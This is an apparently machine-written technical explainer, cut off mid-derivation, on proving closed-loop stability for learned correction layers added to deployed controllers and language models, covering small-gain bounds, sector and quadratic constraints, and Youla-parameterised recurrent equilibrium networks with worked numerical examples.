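# Stability guarantees for learned safety layers added to deployed AI systems

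## What it means for an added safety layer to keep a system stable

A safety layer is a learned component that engineers add to a system already in service to correct, restrict or redirect what that system does. The base system stays the same, so a robot arm keeps its existing controller and a language model keeps its weights. This avoids retraining, which for a large language model takes a great deal of computing and can degrade abilities unrelated to the fault being fixed, as *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu et al., 2025) points out. A separate component is also easier to inspect, limit and remove.

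The safety layer's output changes what the base system does, which in turn shapes the layer's next input. Engineers call the connected pair a closed loop. Because of this feedback, the loop can fail even when each half behaves well alone. Its state can grow without limit, settle in the wrong place, or oscillate forever. Engineers studied these failures in control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with feedback, long before they used neural networks in controllers. A stability guarantee is a proof, from stated assumptions about the base system and the layer, that some or all of these failures cannot happen.

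### Three ways to attach a layer

The simplest kind of layer adds a correction to the existing controller's action, and the machine receives the sum. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adds such a layer to a six-joint robot arm. The arm already had an optimising controller and a disturbance observer, which estimates unmodelled forces by comparing the torque a model of the arm predicts with the torque the controller sent. The observer's filter passes only slow disturbances, up to about 1.78 Hz, so a neural policy (a learned rule from observations to actions) adds a torque meant to cancel what the observer misses. On the real arm, the policy cut tracking error by 27.8%. The existing controller can itself be a neural network. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from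 Dynamics Shifts* (2026) freezes a trained policy and runs a correction channel beside it, with a gate that limits the correction's size and checks its direction.

A layer can also override proposed actions, changing only those that are unsafe. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) describe two versions of this, a safety filter, which alters the action as little as possible, and a shield, which replaces it with one from a backup policy. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the idea to language-model agents. A learned monitor assesses each proposed action, and a recovery policy replaces any that the monitor rejects.

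The remaining option is to steer an internal state. In activation steering, engineers add a vector to a language model's activations, the numbers that pass from one network layer to the next. They usually compute the vector as the difference between the mean activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as feedback control, with the position of the network layer taking the place of time.

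All of these safety layers add a correction. A filter's correction is the action it sends out minus the proposed action, and it is zero most of the time. Steering adds its correction at a different point in the system. The same definitions therefore cover all of them.

### The vocabulary of stability

Take a system whose condition is a single number x, say the gap between a room's temperature and the temperature someone wants, and let it evolve by

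x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + u(t).

Here t is the time step and u is what the safety layer adds. When u = 0, the gap shrinks by a fifth at every step, from 10 to 8 to 6.4 and so on towards zero.

The *state* of a system is the set of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, fixes its future. Schoellig and colleagues write the general case as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)),

where u is the action and w a disturbance, which may be a gust of wind or simply an error in the model. An *equilibrium* x̄ is a resting point, a state that the undisturbed loop never leaves once it is there:

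x̄ = f(x̄, π(x̄), 0),

with π for the rule that computes the action from the state. It is convenient to measure the state from the target, so that the target sits at zero, and to write |x| for the distance from it.

A target is *stable* if trajectories that start near it stay near it:

|x(t)| ≤ a(|x(0)|) for all t,

where a is a continuous, increasing function with a(0) = 0. This is weaker than it sounds, since a system that never moves at all, x(t+1) = x(t), satisfies it. *Asymptotic stability* adds the return to the target:

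|x(t)| ≤ b(|x(0)|, t),

where b increases with the starting distance and fades to zero as t grows. For the room, b is 0.8ᵗ|x(0)|.

Either property may hold only for starts within some distance of the target. The *region of attraction* is the set of starts from which the system does return:

R = { x(0) : x(t) → 0 as t → ∞ }.

The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) stresses in *Physical AI* that a proof of local stability applies only to starting states inside the region it covers. A few successful tests are not enough to infer that region safely. In *Indices of equilibrium points of linear control systems with saturated state feedback*, Yang and Huang (2021) simulated a three-variable system with a capped controller and found two starting states that lead back to the target, while the point halfway between them does not.

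Real systems suffer disturbances all the time, and for them the useful notion is *input-to-state stability*:

|x(t)| ≤ b(|x(0)|, t) + s(largest |w| so far),

where s, like a, increases from s(0) = 0. The effect of the start dies away, and what is left is an error no larger than the disturbance can account for. In the room, the layer's action u enters exactly as a disturbance would. Unrolling the recursion gives the sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, which adds up to 5, so that

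|x(t)| ≤ 0.8ᵗ|x(0)| + 5 × (largest |u| so far).

The *gain* of a system measures amplification over a whole signal instead of moment by moment. With ‖u‖ for the square root of the sum of u(t)² over time, a system with output y has gain at most γ if

‖y‖ ≤ γ‖u‖ + κ(x(0)),

where κ depends only on the starting state. The room, with x for its output, has gain 5: a long, constant push of size 1 ends up holding the temperature 5 away from its target. Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, start from a base system with finite gain, and they note that an unstable machine qualifies too once a stabilising controller runs on it. That covers most base systems that anyone would want to deploy.

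*Contraction* drops the target altogether. Run the system twice, from different starts a and b but with the same inputs, and require the two trajectories to close in on each other:

|xᵃ(t) − xᵇ(t)| ≤ Kρᵗ|xᵃ(0) − xᵇ(0)|, with ρ < 1.

The room satisfies this with K = 1 and ρ = 0.8. Barbara, Wang and colleagues argue in *React to Surprises* (2025) that learned controllers need a property like this because they must work under a wide range of conditions, including some absent from the training data, and stability around one known resting point covers too little of that range.

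### Lyapunov's direct method

Checking any of these definitions directly would mean following every trajectory forever. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a method that requires looking only one step ahead. It uses a function V of the state that, like stored energy, is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and grows with distance from the target. If V never increases from one step to the next, the target is stable. If V decreases at every step by at least c(|x|), where c is again an increasing function that starts at zero, the target is asymptotically stable. A function with these properties is called a Lyapunov function, and it serves as a certificate because checking the inequality is enough to verify the claim.

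The proof is short when the state is one number and V(x) = x². Suppose x(t+1) = f(x(t)) with f continuous, and suppose f(x)² < x² for every x other than zero. Then |x(t)| never increases, which is enough for stability. Since |x(t)| also never goes below zero, it must approach some limit L. If L were greater than zero, the state would stay in the range L ≤ |x| ≤ |x(0)|. On that range the drop x² − f(x)² is continuous and positive, so it has a smallest value m > 0. V would then fall by at least m at each step and be negative after more than x(0)²/m steps, which is impossible because V is a square. Hence L = 0 and the state converges to the target.

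For the room without a layer, V goes from x² to 0.64x², a drop of 0.36x² at every step. With the layer's action left in, the choice V(x) = |x| gives

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ −0.2|x(t)| + |u(t)|.

So V must fall whenever |x| exceeds 5|u|. Lyapunov's method proves input-to-state stability this way, by showing that the system's own pull towards the target outweighs the disturbance unless the state is already close to the target.

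### What a harmless layer can do to a harmless system

Now add a layer that computes u = 0.3x. On its own it is as tame as a component can be, since it multiplies its input by 0.3 and has no memory. The base system is stable. But the loop follows

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.3x(t) = 1.1x(t),

and the gap grows by a tenth at every step, to more than ten times its size after 25 steps. The layer's gain of 0.3 times the base system's gain of 5 is 1.5, and the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only when that product is below 1.

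Reversing the sign makes the layer oppose the deviation. With u = −0.3x, the factor drops to 0.5 and the room recovers faster than before. But a correction in the right direction can still be too strong. With u = −2x, the factor is −1.2 and the state overshoots the target by more each time. Delay can also make a stable layer unstable. With u = −1.5x, the factor is −0.7, which is stable, but if the same layer uses the measurement from one step earlier, the swings keep growing. *Physical AI* notes that negative feedback is not the same as stability, and lists excessive gain and delay among the reasons. According to Barbara and colleagues, designers of residual learning usually do not enforce closed-loop stability.

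### Capping the layer

Suppose the engineer keeps u = 0.3x but caps its output at c in either direction. Since |u| never exceeds c, the input-to-state bound implies that the state ends up within 5c of the target, plus a remainder that fades over time. This holds for any layer with that cap, including one with random weights.

The cap does not guarantee that the state returns to the target. Near zero the cap is inactive and each step still multiplies the state by 1.1, so even the smallest deviation grows. Once x passes c/0.3, about 3.3c, the layer's output stays at c and the loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + c, which has a resting point where 0.2x = c, at x = 5c. By symmetry there is another at −5c. The state ends at 5c from any positive start and at −5c from any negative start, and stays at zero only if it starts at exactly zero. The base system's only resting point was the target. Adding the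 capped layer makes that point unstable and creates the two others. If the cap is applied to the overcorrecting layer u = −2x instead, the state keeps swinging between roughly +0.56c and −0.56c.

Limiting the layer's authority therefore keeps the system's state bounded but does not guarantee that it converges. Kim and colleagues use for V the cost that the arm's controller minimises, and derive an inequality of the same form as the one for the room. V changes per step by at most −p|x|² + q|d|, where d is the part of the disturbance that nothing has cancelled and p and q are constants. They fix a radius r for the tracking error and use it to calculate the largest uncancelled disturbance the arm can absorb, pr²/q. From the same analysis they derive a cap on the learned torque that varies with the arm's state. With this cap, the error stays within the certified envelope whatever the network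 outputs, but the proof does not show that it goes to zero. The guarantee also requires V to be well behaved in a region around the target. The researchers assume that such a region exists, because constructing it for a six-joint arm is intractable. They estimate p from data to check that V decreases in practice, which is reasonable engineering, but the proof still depends on the assumption.

*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) states the same limit. The method adds a correction to the controller of a walking robot with unknown faults. Its design keeps the correction bounded, but the paper does not claim global convergence, explaining that a proof is infeasible for such a complicated machine.

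The state stays bounded because the base system is stable by itself, and the cap only preserves this. With 1.2 in place of 0.8, the base system is unstable, and the layer u = −0.5x has to stabilise it. Close to the target the combined factor is 0.7, so the state converges. With the layer capped at c, there are again resting points at +5c and −5c, but they now mark the edge of the region of attraction, and any state that starts beyond them grows without limit. Yang and Huang prove a general version in continuous time, for systems whose modes are all unstable and which are stabilised by a single capped input. Apart from special cases, such a loop has three resting points when the number of state variables is odd and only the target when it is even.

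Even without a cap, a layer can leave the state in the wrong place. If a constant disturbance w acts on the room, the layer u = −kx makes the state settle at w/(0.2 + k). A larger k shrinks this offset, but k must stay below 1.8 or the state oscillates without settling, so the offset always exceeds half of w. Nguyen and colleagues show that the common forms of activation steering are proportional feedback of this kind. For suitable strengths they are input-to-state stable, but an error remains as long as the disturbance does.

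### Stable is not the same as safe

In ordinary speech a system that returns to its target sounds like a safe one. Control theorists use "safe" for something else, *forward invariance* of a permitted set S:

if x(0) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t.

Neither stability nor safety implies the other. *Physical AI* gives the example of a stable robot that goes through an obstacle on its way to the goal. Similarly, if the room starts at 4 with no layer and values between 2 and 3 are forbidden, the state moves to 3.2 and then to 2.56, inside the forbidden band, even though it converges to zero. A system can also stay safe without being stable. If the room uses the capped layer u = 0.3x and all states within 6c of the target are permitted, the state can never leave the permitted range, since the next state is at most 0.8 × 6c + c = 5.8c from the target. But from almost every start, it never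 returns to the target.

Safety also requires more than staying within the limits now, because there can be states within them from which, as Schoellig and colleagues point out, no action prevents a later violation. The runaway system with factor 1.2 has many such states. If the limit is 10c and the strongest available action is c, the state x = 6c is well inside the limit, but even with the layer acting at full strength it moves to 6.2c, then 6.44c, and crosses 10c on the ninth step. A layer of that strength can keep the state within the limit indefinitely only if the state starts between −5c and +5c. A safety filter has to keep the system inside this smaller set. One common way to describe such a set is with a control barrier function, which is non-negative exactly on the states in the set.

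## Limiting the strength of the layer: gain bounds and quadratic constraints

A bound on the layer's gain limits how strongly the layer responds to small deviations, which a cap on its output does not. Under this bound, the correction has to shrink along with the signal that prompts it. If the bound is tight enough, the state returns to the target, and the proof is short.

### The small-gain theorem

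Suppose the base system has gain γ and the layer has gain μ. Let d be an outside disturbance that acts on the base system together with the layer's output u, and write ‖x‖_T for ‖x‖ with the sum stopped at time T. The gain bounds are

‖x‖_T ≤ γ(‖u‖_T + ‖d‖_T) + κ₁,

‖u‖_T ≤ μ‖x‖_T + κ₂,

where κ₁ and κ₂ depend only on the starting states. Substituting the bound on u into the bound on x and collecting terms gives

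(1 − γμ)‖x‖_T ≤ γ‖d‖_T + γκ₂ + κ₁.

If γμ < 1, we can divide by 1 − γμ. With no disturbance, the right-hand side does not depend on T, so the sum of |x(t)|² over all time is finite. The terms therefore tend to zero, so the state converges to the target. With a disturbance, the loop has gain at most γ/(1 − γμ). We sum only up to a finite time T because ‖x‖ over all time might be infinite, and an infinite quantity cannot be subtracted from both sides.

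The room from the previous section has gain 5, so any layer with gain below 0.2 is safe to connect. The layer may be nonlinear, have memory, or vary over time. It may also act late, since a delay does not change the size of a signal. For example, the correction u = −0.15x keeps the loop stable even if it arrives a hundred steps after the measurement.

For the simple layer u = kx, the theorem can be compared with the exact answer. The loop multiplies the state by 0.8 + k at each step, so it is stable when k is between −1.8 and 0.2. The theorem certifies only values between −0.2 and 0.2, a fifth of that range. It misses no stable positive values, because at k = 0.2 a deviation no longer decays. The stable values it misses are all negative, where the layer opposes the deviation. No test that uses the gain alone could certify them, because k and −k have the same gain, and allowing a gain above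 0.2 would also allow unstable positive values.

### Residual reinforcement learning and the price of a gain bound

In residual reinforcement learning, engineers train an additive layer by trial and error, adjusting its weights over many simulated runs to improve a score. The machine receives u = K(y) + Q(y), where K is the fixed controller, Q the layer's network and y the measurements. The fixed controller ensures that even the earliest runs go tolerably well.

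This procedure does not enforce stability. The runs are finite, so a loop that diverges slowly can score well on all of them. Barbara and colleagues show this on a standard two-variable control problem whose best controllers lie close to unstable ones. They trained residual layers on runs of 100 seconds. After 1,500 and 4,000 rounds of training, the layers beat the fixed controller over 100 seconds, but longer runs diverged. The layers were recurrent equilibrium networks, which are stable on their own by construction, so the instability came from connecting them to the rest of the loop.

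The same thing happened when the task was to balance a pole on a cart, where the pole's mass could be anything from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. An ordinary recurrent residual layer worked with the nominal mass and the heaviest one. With the lightest pole, it behaved well for about as long as a training run and then diverged.

The small-gain theorem could supply the missing guarantee, if training were restricted to networks with a small enough gain. For networks the usual measure is a *Lipschitz bound*, a number L such that

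|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L|a − b|

for all inputs a and b. Barbara and colleagues imposed such a bound on the cart, and for the residual layer it came out at 0.15. When they fed the network the disturbance estimate in place of the raw measurement, the same theorem allowed 1.7. A fixed filter ahead of the network also amplified twenty times more in that arrangement, so the real difference in authority is much larger than the two figures suggest. The explanation is that the disturbance estimate leaves out whatever the model predicted, including most of the machine's response to the layer. The loop through the layer is therefore much weaker, and the layer can be stronger. The residual version, held to its tight bound, suffered what they call an "extreme drop in performance". It was stable, but there was little it could usefully do.

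The filter recovers some of the loss by allowing the layer a higher gain at frequencies where the system responds weakly. The room's gain of 5 is its response to constant signals, the worst case. The room multiplies a signal that changes sign at every step by only 1/1.8, or about 0.56, so a linear layer that responded only to such signals could have a gain of almost 1.8, nine times the general limit. On the cart, the filter lets the network act more strongly at moderately high frequencies, where it can correct the pole quickly. Without the filter, a single limit applied at every frequency, and training settled at worse performance.

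### Sector bounds

A more direct remedy is to describe the layer by more than its size. A function φ lies in the *sector* [α, β] if

(φ(v) − αv)(βv − φ(v)) ≥ 0 for every v,

which means that its graph stays between the lines through the origin with slopes α and β. Suppose the room's layer computes u = φ(x), where φ lies in a sector whose slopes are strictly between −1.8 and 0.2. Then 0.8x + φ(x) is always smaller in size than x by at least a fixed percentage, and the state converges. The sector thus recovers the whole of the exact range, and for nonlinear layers too.

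The sector test does not cover delays, because its proof assumes that the layer responds to the current state. The layer u = −1.5x passes the test, although the previous section showed that it destabilises the room if its measurement is one step old. The small-gain test rejects this layer with or without the delay. An engineer who relies on the sector test therefore has to be sure that the layer acts on current measurements.

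Sectors are useful for neural networks because the common activation functions lie in simple sectors. Tanh and ReLU (which passes positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero) lie in the sector [0, 1]. The rest of a feedforward network is linear, apart from constant offsets.

### A stability test, step by step

Take a layer with a single neuron, u = −1.5 tanh(x). Its gain is 1.5, so its product with the room's gain is 7.5 and the small-gain theorem does not apply. Write w for tanh(x) and try V(x) = x² as a Lyapunov function. Over one step V changes by

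(0.8x − 1.5w)² − x² = −0.36x² − 2.4xw + 2.25w².

If w could be any number at all, this could be positive. But the sector [0, 1] guarantees that w(x − w) ≥ 0. Adding 2.4 times that quantity to the change in V leaves

−0.36x² − 0.15w²,

which is negative unless x and w are both zero. Since the added quantity was never negative, the change in V must itself be at least this far below zero. V therefore falls at every step, from every starting state. The proof never used the formula for tanh, only its sector, so it holds for every activation function in that sector. For u = −k tanh(x), a suitable multiplier exists for every k between 0 and 1.8, which again is the exact limit.

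Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, carry out the same calculation for a linear base system and a feedforward network of any size. They separate the network's weights from its activation functions, leave the weights unchanged, and replace each activation, which has input vᵢ and output wᵢ, with a sector constraint. For tanh the sector [0, 1] is often too loose, so they use a narrower one that holds only over a limited range of inputs. If vᵢ stays between −1 and 1, tanh lies in the sector [0.76, 1], and if it stays between −0.1 and 0.1, in [0.997, 1]. The range assumed for the first layer's inputs determines the ranges for all later layers.

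A solver then looks for a symmetric positive definite matrix P, which defines V(x) = xᵀPx when x is measured from the target, and a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each activation, such that

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) + Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

for all x and w that are not both zero, with v and w also measured from their values at the target. Every term is quadratic, so the condition amounts to requiring that one large symmetric matrix be negative definite. The unknowns P and λ enter that matrix linearly. This makes it a *linear matrix inequality*, a type of problem that standard software solves by convex optimisation, with no risk of getting stuck at a merely local solution. A further set of inequalities keeps the ellipsoid V(x) ≤ 1 inside the region where the assumed input ranges hold.

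If the solver succeeds, the target is asymptotically stable and the ellipsoid is part of its region of attraction. This follows by induction, because whenever the state is in the ellipsoid, the sector constraints hold, so V decreases and the next state is also in the ellipsoid. If the solver fails, the test is inconclusive, since the loop may still be stable because of properties that the sector constraints don't capture.

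A narrow assumed input range gives tight sectors, which make the inequality easier to satisfy, but it confines the ellipsoid to a small region. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values for the range and keeping the one that certifies the largest region. Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties*, face the same choice for systems modelled by recurrent networks, and let the design procedure determine the width of each sector. Under mild assumptions, their conditions on the model always have a solution in some sufficiently small region, but the disturbances must then be small enough for the state to remain there.

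Yin and colleagues applied their test to an inverted pendulum with two state variables and a neural network controller with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, trained by reinforcement learning. The motor's torque was capped and the pendulum's dynamics were nonlinear. They certified an ellipsoid of starting states with angles under 0.73 radians, or about 42 degrees. Shah and Cortés (2025), in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, use similar constraints to design a controller for a four-variable system in which the network is part of the model. They accept a somewhat more cautious result to make the problem convex. Both systems are small by the standards of modern machine learning. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) lists alternatives to quadratic constraints, including over-approximating the set of states that the loop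 can reach and comparing the network with an optimisation-based controller already known to be robust.

### Integral quadratic constraints

The pendulum's equations contain a sine, and its motor saturates. Neither is a neural network, yet the test covers both, because all it requires of a component is a quadratic inequality between its input p and its output q. The general form is an *integral quadratic constraint*. Pass p and q through a fixed, stable linear filter, call the result r, and require

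Σ r(t)ᵀM r(t) ≥ 0, summed from t = 0 to N, for every N,

where M is a fixed symmetric matrix. A gain bound fits this form, with γ²|p|² − |q|² as the quantity in the sum. So does a sector bound, since an inequality that holds at every step also holds for the sum. Other choices of filter and matrix describe time delays or dynamics that the model leaves out. The analyst adds each constraint to the matrix inequality with its own multiplier, and the proof runs as before.

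A sector limits an activation's output at one moment. Because the filter has memory, it can also express the "off-by-one" constraint, which relates consecutive moments using the fact that the activation function's slope is limited too. This gives a larger certified region, but each activation adds one variable to the state on which V depends. For the pendulum's controller, this would add 64 rows and columns to P, while the pendulum itself needs only two, and Yin and colleagues used only sectors for the activations there.

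### Where the matrix inequalities become too large

Even without such filters, the matrix has a row for every activation in the network. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) measured the network size at which this becomes impractical. They used base systems with one and five state variables, networks with 50 neurons per network layer, and a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The full test worked with 60 network layers (3,000 activations) but ran out of memory with 80.

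The small-gain test avoids the problem by reducing the whole network to its Lipschitz bound. Multiplying the largest amplifications of all the weight matrices gives a valid but usually very loose bound. LipSDP finds a much tighter bound by applying quadratic constraints to all activations at once, so it has the same difficulty with large networks. Methods that need less computation handle one network layer at a time, either solving a small problem for each or using a formula. The size of the remaining control problem does not depend on the network's depth.

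Wang and colleagues also propose an intermediate test. They split the large inequality into one part for the base system and one for the network, joined by three auxiliary matrices. Fixing those matrices as multiples of the identity and zero reproduces the small-gain test. Their method adjusts the matrices over several rounds, using a fast Lipschitz method for most of the network. The remaining inequalities grow only with the size of the base system and the widths of the last two network layers. The search may fail to find a certificate even if one exists.

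The table gives the smallest bound that each approach certified on the loop's gain from disturbance to output. A smaller bound is tighter.

| Test | One state, 60 network layers | Five states, 60 network layers | Five states, 5,000 network layers | Spacecraft docking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix inequality | 6.41 | 7.68 | out of memory | 1.15 |
| Intermediate test | 6.46 | 7.75 | 7.72 | 1.23 |
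| Small gain | 7.14 | 9.20 | 10.29 | 1.79 |

The small-gain figures depend heavily on which Lipschitz method is used. With one state and 60 network layers, they range from 7.14 to 9.16. At the largest size, the best Lipschitz method ran out of memory and another took more than an hour.

All these bounds are incremental, meaning they compare two runs of the same loop. Wang and colleagues chose this form because the constant offsets in a network can move the loop's resting point or remove it. Like contraction, the corresponding stability result does not determine where the trajectories end up. A layer that always outputs 1 has a Lipschitz bound of zero and passes any such test, but it makes the room settle at 5. Proving convergence to the target also requires showing that at least one trajectory goes there, for example by checking that the target is still a resting point of the loop.

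The docking case is the closest of these tests to a safety layer. The base system is a 12 kg spacecraft whose fixed linear controller guides it towards another craft, and the layer is a residual network with 514 activations that corrects the thrust. The analysis allows each thruster's strength to be off by up to 5%. The small-gain bound is 56% larger than the bound from the full matrix inequality. The laptop could still solve the full inequality, so an engineer doesn't need to accept the looser bound for a residual layer of this size.

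## Recurrent compensators that are stable whatever their weights

A layer needs a gain limit because its output feeds back to it through the base system. Without this feedback, any layer that is stable by itself would be safe to connect. Engineers can remove the feedback by running a model of the base system alongside the real one and giving the layer only the difference between the model's predictions and the sensor measurements.

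### Feeding the layer the disturbance estimate

Take the room again, now with an outside disturbance w:

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

From the previous state and the previous action, the model predicts 0.8x(t−1) + u(t−1). Subtracting this from the measured state gives the disturbance estimate

ŵ(t) = x(t) − 0.8x(t−1) − u(t−1) = w(t−1).

At the start there is no prediction to subtract, so ŵ(0) = x(0). After that, the layer's earlier output u(t−1) is part of both the measurement and the prediction, so it cancels in the subtraction and the layer's input does not depend on its past outputs.

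Suppose the layer computes u(t) = mŵ(t). The room then follows

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + mw(t−1) + w(t).

The factor 0.8 is unchanged, so the loop is stable for every m. If the layer instead multiplies the state itself by k, the loop is stable only for k between −1.8 and 0.2.

Every value of m keeps the system stable, but training still has to find one that performs well. If the room starts at 10 with no further disturbance, m = −0.8 brings it to the target in one step. With m = 100, the state jumps to 1,008 and takes another 21 steps to fall back below 10.

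The base system must already be stable, since a layer that always outputs zero is itself stable but does nothing to stop a runaway state. If a separate controller provides that stability, the model must include that controller.

### From linear controllers to nonlinear ones

The idea predates neural networks in control. In the mid-1970s Youla and his co-workers and, independently, Kučera described all the linear controllers that stabilise a given linear system. Barbara and colleagues use a form of their result that suits added layers. The engineer starts from one stabilising controller and adds the output of Q, a stable linear system that acts on the disturbance estimate. Q is called the Youla parameter. In this Youla parameterisation, every stable Q gives a stabilising controller, and every linear stabilising controller corresponds to some stable Q.

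This structure also makes optimisation easier. In the room example, the state is the response to w plus the response to Q's output, so it depends linearly on Q, and common measures of performance are convex in Q. With u = kx, the state depends nonlinearly on k, through powers of 0.8 + k. Process engineers use the same structure and call it *internal model control* because the controller contains a model of the process.

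Extensions to nonlinear systems date from the 1980s, but Barbara and colleagues note that the basic theory lacked constructive tools. Those came later, partly from neural networks that are stable whatever their weights. A nonlinear layer can be useful even on a linear base system. In *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024) point out that nonlinear controllers can do much better than linear ones when the cost function is nonlinear, or when each part of a large network has its own controller with only local information.

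### The theorem in both directions

Saccani and colleagues state the nonlinear result in a form adapted from Furieri and colleagues. Write F(x, u) for the model's prediction of the state signal, and let the layer be an operator M, a rule that turns a whole input signal into a whole output signal:

u = M(x − F(x, u)).

An operator is stable here if every input signal of finite size produces an output signal of finite size. Size can mean ‖·‖ as defined earlier, or the largest value the signal takes, among other choices. The theorem has two halves:

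1. If M is stable, the closed loop is stable.
2. If a controller C makes the closed loop stable, some stable M reproduces C exactly.

The proof that a stable M suffices relies on the model being exact, so that x − F(x, u) equals the true disturbance w and u = M(w). Because M is stable, u has finite size whenever w does. The base system is also stable, so when both w and u have finite size, its state does too.

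For the converse, let M be the map from disturbances to actions that C produces in its own closed loop. M is stable because that loop is stable. The loop with C and the loop with M start from the same state because the initial state does not depend on the controller. If their states and actions agree up to some time, the base system takes them to the same next state, so by induction they agree at all times.

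The room shows what such an M looks like. The controller u = −0.3x gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t). A layer can reproduce it from the disturbance estimate alone, with one memory variable q:

q(t) = 0.5q(t−1) + ŵ(t), u(t) = −0.3q(t).

This layer is stable. Doing the same for the runaway controller u = 0.3x gives a memory that follows q(t) = 1.1q(t−1) + ŵ(t), which is unstable. Requiring M to be stable therefore excludes the runaway controller and keeps the good one. The small-gain theorem would exclude both, because each has a gain of 0.3, above the limit of 0.2.

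The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The base system is stable with finite gain, either by itself or together with its existing controller.
- The model is exact.
- The layer receives the full state at every step.
- The disturbance, which includes the starting state as its first entry, has finite size. If size means ‖·‖, the disturbance must die out, and the state then converges to the target. For a disturbance that persists, size has to mean the largest value, and the theorem promises only that the state stays bounded.
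- The layer uses only present and past inputs, and its weights stay fixed while it runs. Changing them in operation requires further conditions.

Furieri and colleagues add a qualification for base systems that need a stabilising controller. If that controller is not stable on its own, a stable M still gives a stable loop, but some stabilising controllers may correspond only to an unstable M.

The converse half covers the set of all stable operators, which no computer can search. Engineers instead search a family with finitely many weights, so they may miss the best controller. They need a large family with no unstable members.

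### A network that is stable for every weight vector

Keeping an ordinary recurrent network stable during training is hard because the set of stable weight matrices is not convex, so training that moves in a straight line from one set of stable weights to another can pass through unstable ones. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 4) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (4, 0) each send every state to zero within two steps. Their average has rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), and it doubles the state (1, 1) at every step.

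Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, avoid this by changing what the training algorithm adjusts. Their network has a memory q and a vector z of activation outputs. Used as the layer, it computes

q(t+1) = Aq(t) + B₁z(t) + B₂ŵ(t),

z(t) = σ(C₁q(t) + D₁₁z(t) + D₁₂ŵ(t)),

u(t) = C₂q(t) + D₂₁z(t) + D₂₂ŵ(t),

where σ applies an activation function such as tanh to each entry. The vector z appears on both sides of the middle equation, so the network has to solve for it at each step. The solution is an equilibrium of that equation, hence the name. If D₁₁ has non-zero entries only below its diagonal, each activation depends only on those before it, and the computer can work through them in order. An ordinary deep network is a special case of this kind. Revay and colleagues report that this simpler version often does about as well as the general one.

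The stability proof uses the quadratic constraints of the previous section. Because the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, the network is contracting if its weights satisfy a certain matrix inequality. The same inequality ensures that the equation for z has exactly one solution, as *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) explains. A designer could impose the inequality as a constraint during training, but solving matrix inequalities at each training step is feasible only for fairly small networks.

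Revay and colleagues instead construct the weights so that the inequality always holds. The smallest example is a layer with one memory variable and no activations, q(t+1) = aq(t) + ŵ(t), which is stable when |a| < 1. The training algorithm does not adjust a directly. It adjusts two unrestricted numbers θ₁ and θ₂, from which the program computes

a = 2θ₁θ₂ / (θ₁² + θ₂² + ε),

with ε a small positive constant. Because 2|θ₁θ₂| is never larger than θ₁² + θ₂², |a| is below 1 for every choice of θ₁ and θ₂, and suitable choices reach every value between −1 and 1. The full construction relies on the corresponding fact for matrices, that XᵀX is never negative in any direction, whatever X is. The program forms a positive definite matrix from an unrestricted X and reads the network's weights off its blocks.

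The survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) calls this a direct parameterisation, whereas a convex parameterisation keeps the inequality as a constraint. The direct version gives up convexity, which neural network training rarely has anyway, and allows standard gradient methods to work without modification. The designer can also prescribe a gain bound that holds for every weight vector.

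Together with the theorem, this gives a layer that engineers can train like any other network. Stability does not depend on the result of the optimisation, so the loop is stable over infinite time even if the training objective covers only a few seconds of simulated operation and a few sampled disturbances, or if the optimiser stops early or settles in a poor local minimum.

Revay and colleagues also allow constant offsets in the equations. The offsets do not affect contraction, but they can move the loop's resting point, so a designer who wants the state to return to the target must leave them out or make them cancel.

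Barbara and colleagues note that solving for z can be slow in a large network and that the construction makes it hard to build in sparse structures such as convolutions. The theory, however, would also work with any other family of stable operators.

### When the model is slightly wrong

An exact model is the least realistic of the assumptions. Suppose the model says 0.8 but the room's true factor is 0.9. The disturbance estimate becomes

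ŵ(t) = x(t) − 0.8x(t−1) − u(t−1) = 0.1x(t−1) + w(t−1).

A tenth of the state now leaks into the layer's input, and the state depends on what the layer did before. Feedback is back. With u(t) = mŵ(t) and no disturbance, the loop follows

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1mx(t−1).

It is stable when both roots of z² − 0.9z − 0.1m = 0 are smaller than 1 in magnitude, which holds exactly for m between −10 and 1. At m = 1 the two coefficients sum to 1, so a constant deviation never decays. At m = 2 a deviation eventually grows by about 8% per step. At m = −10 the state oscillates forever, with a period of a little under six steps. With the exact model, it was stable at all of these values of m.

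The direction of the error also matters. If the true factor were 0.7, the stable range would run from −3 to 10. An engineer who knows only that the model is off by at most 0.1 must therefore keep m between −3 and 1.

Furieri and colleagues prove a general condition for this case. Let δ be the gain of the model error, γ the gain of the true base system and μ the gain of the layer. The disturbance estimate is now the true disturbance plus the model error, which gives

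‖ŵ‖ ≤ δ(‖x‖ + ‖u‖) + ‖w‖.

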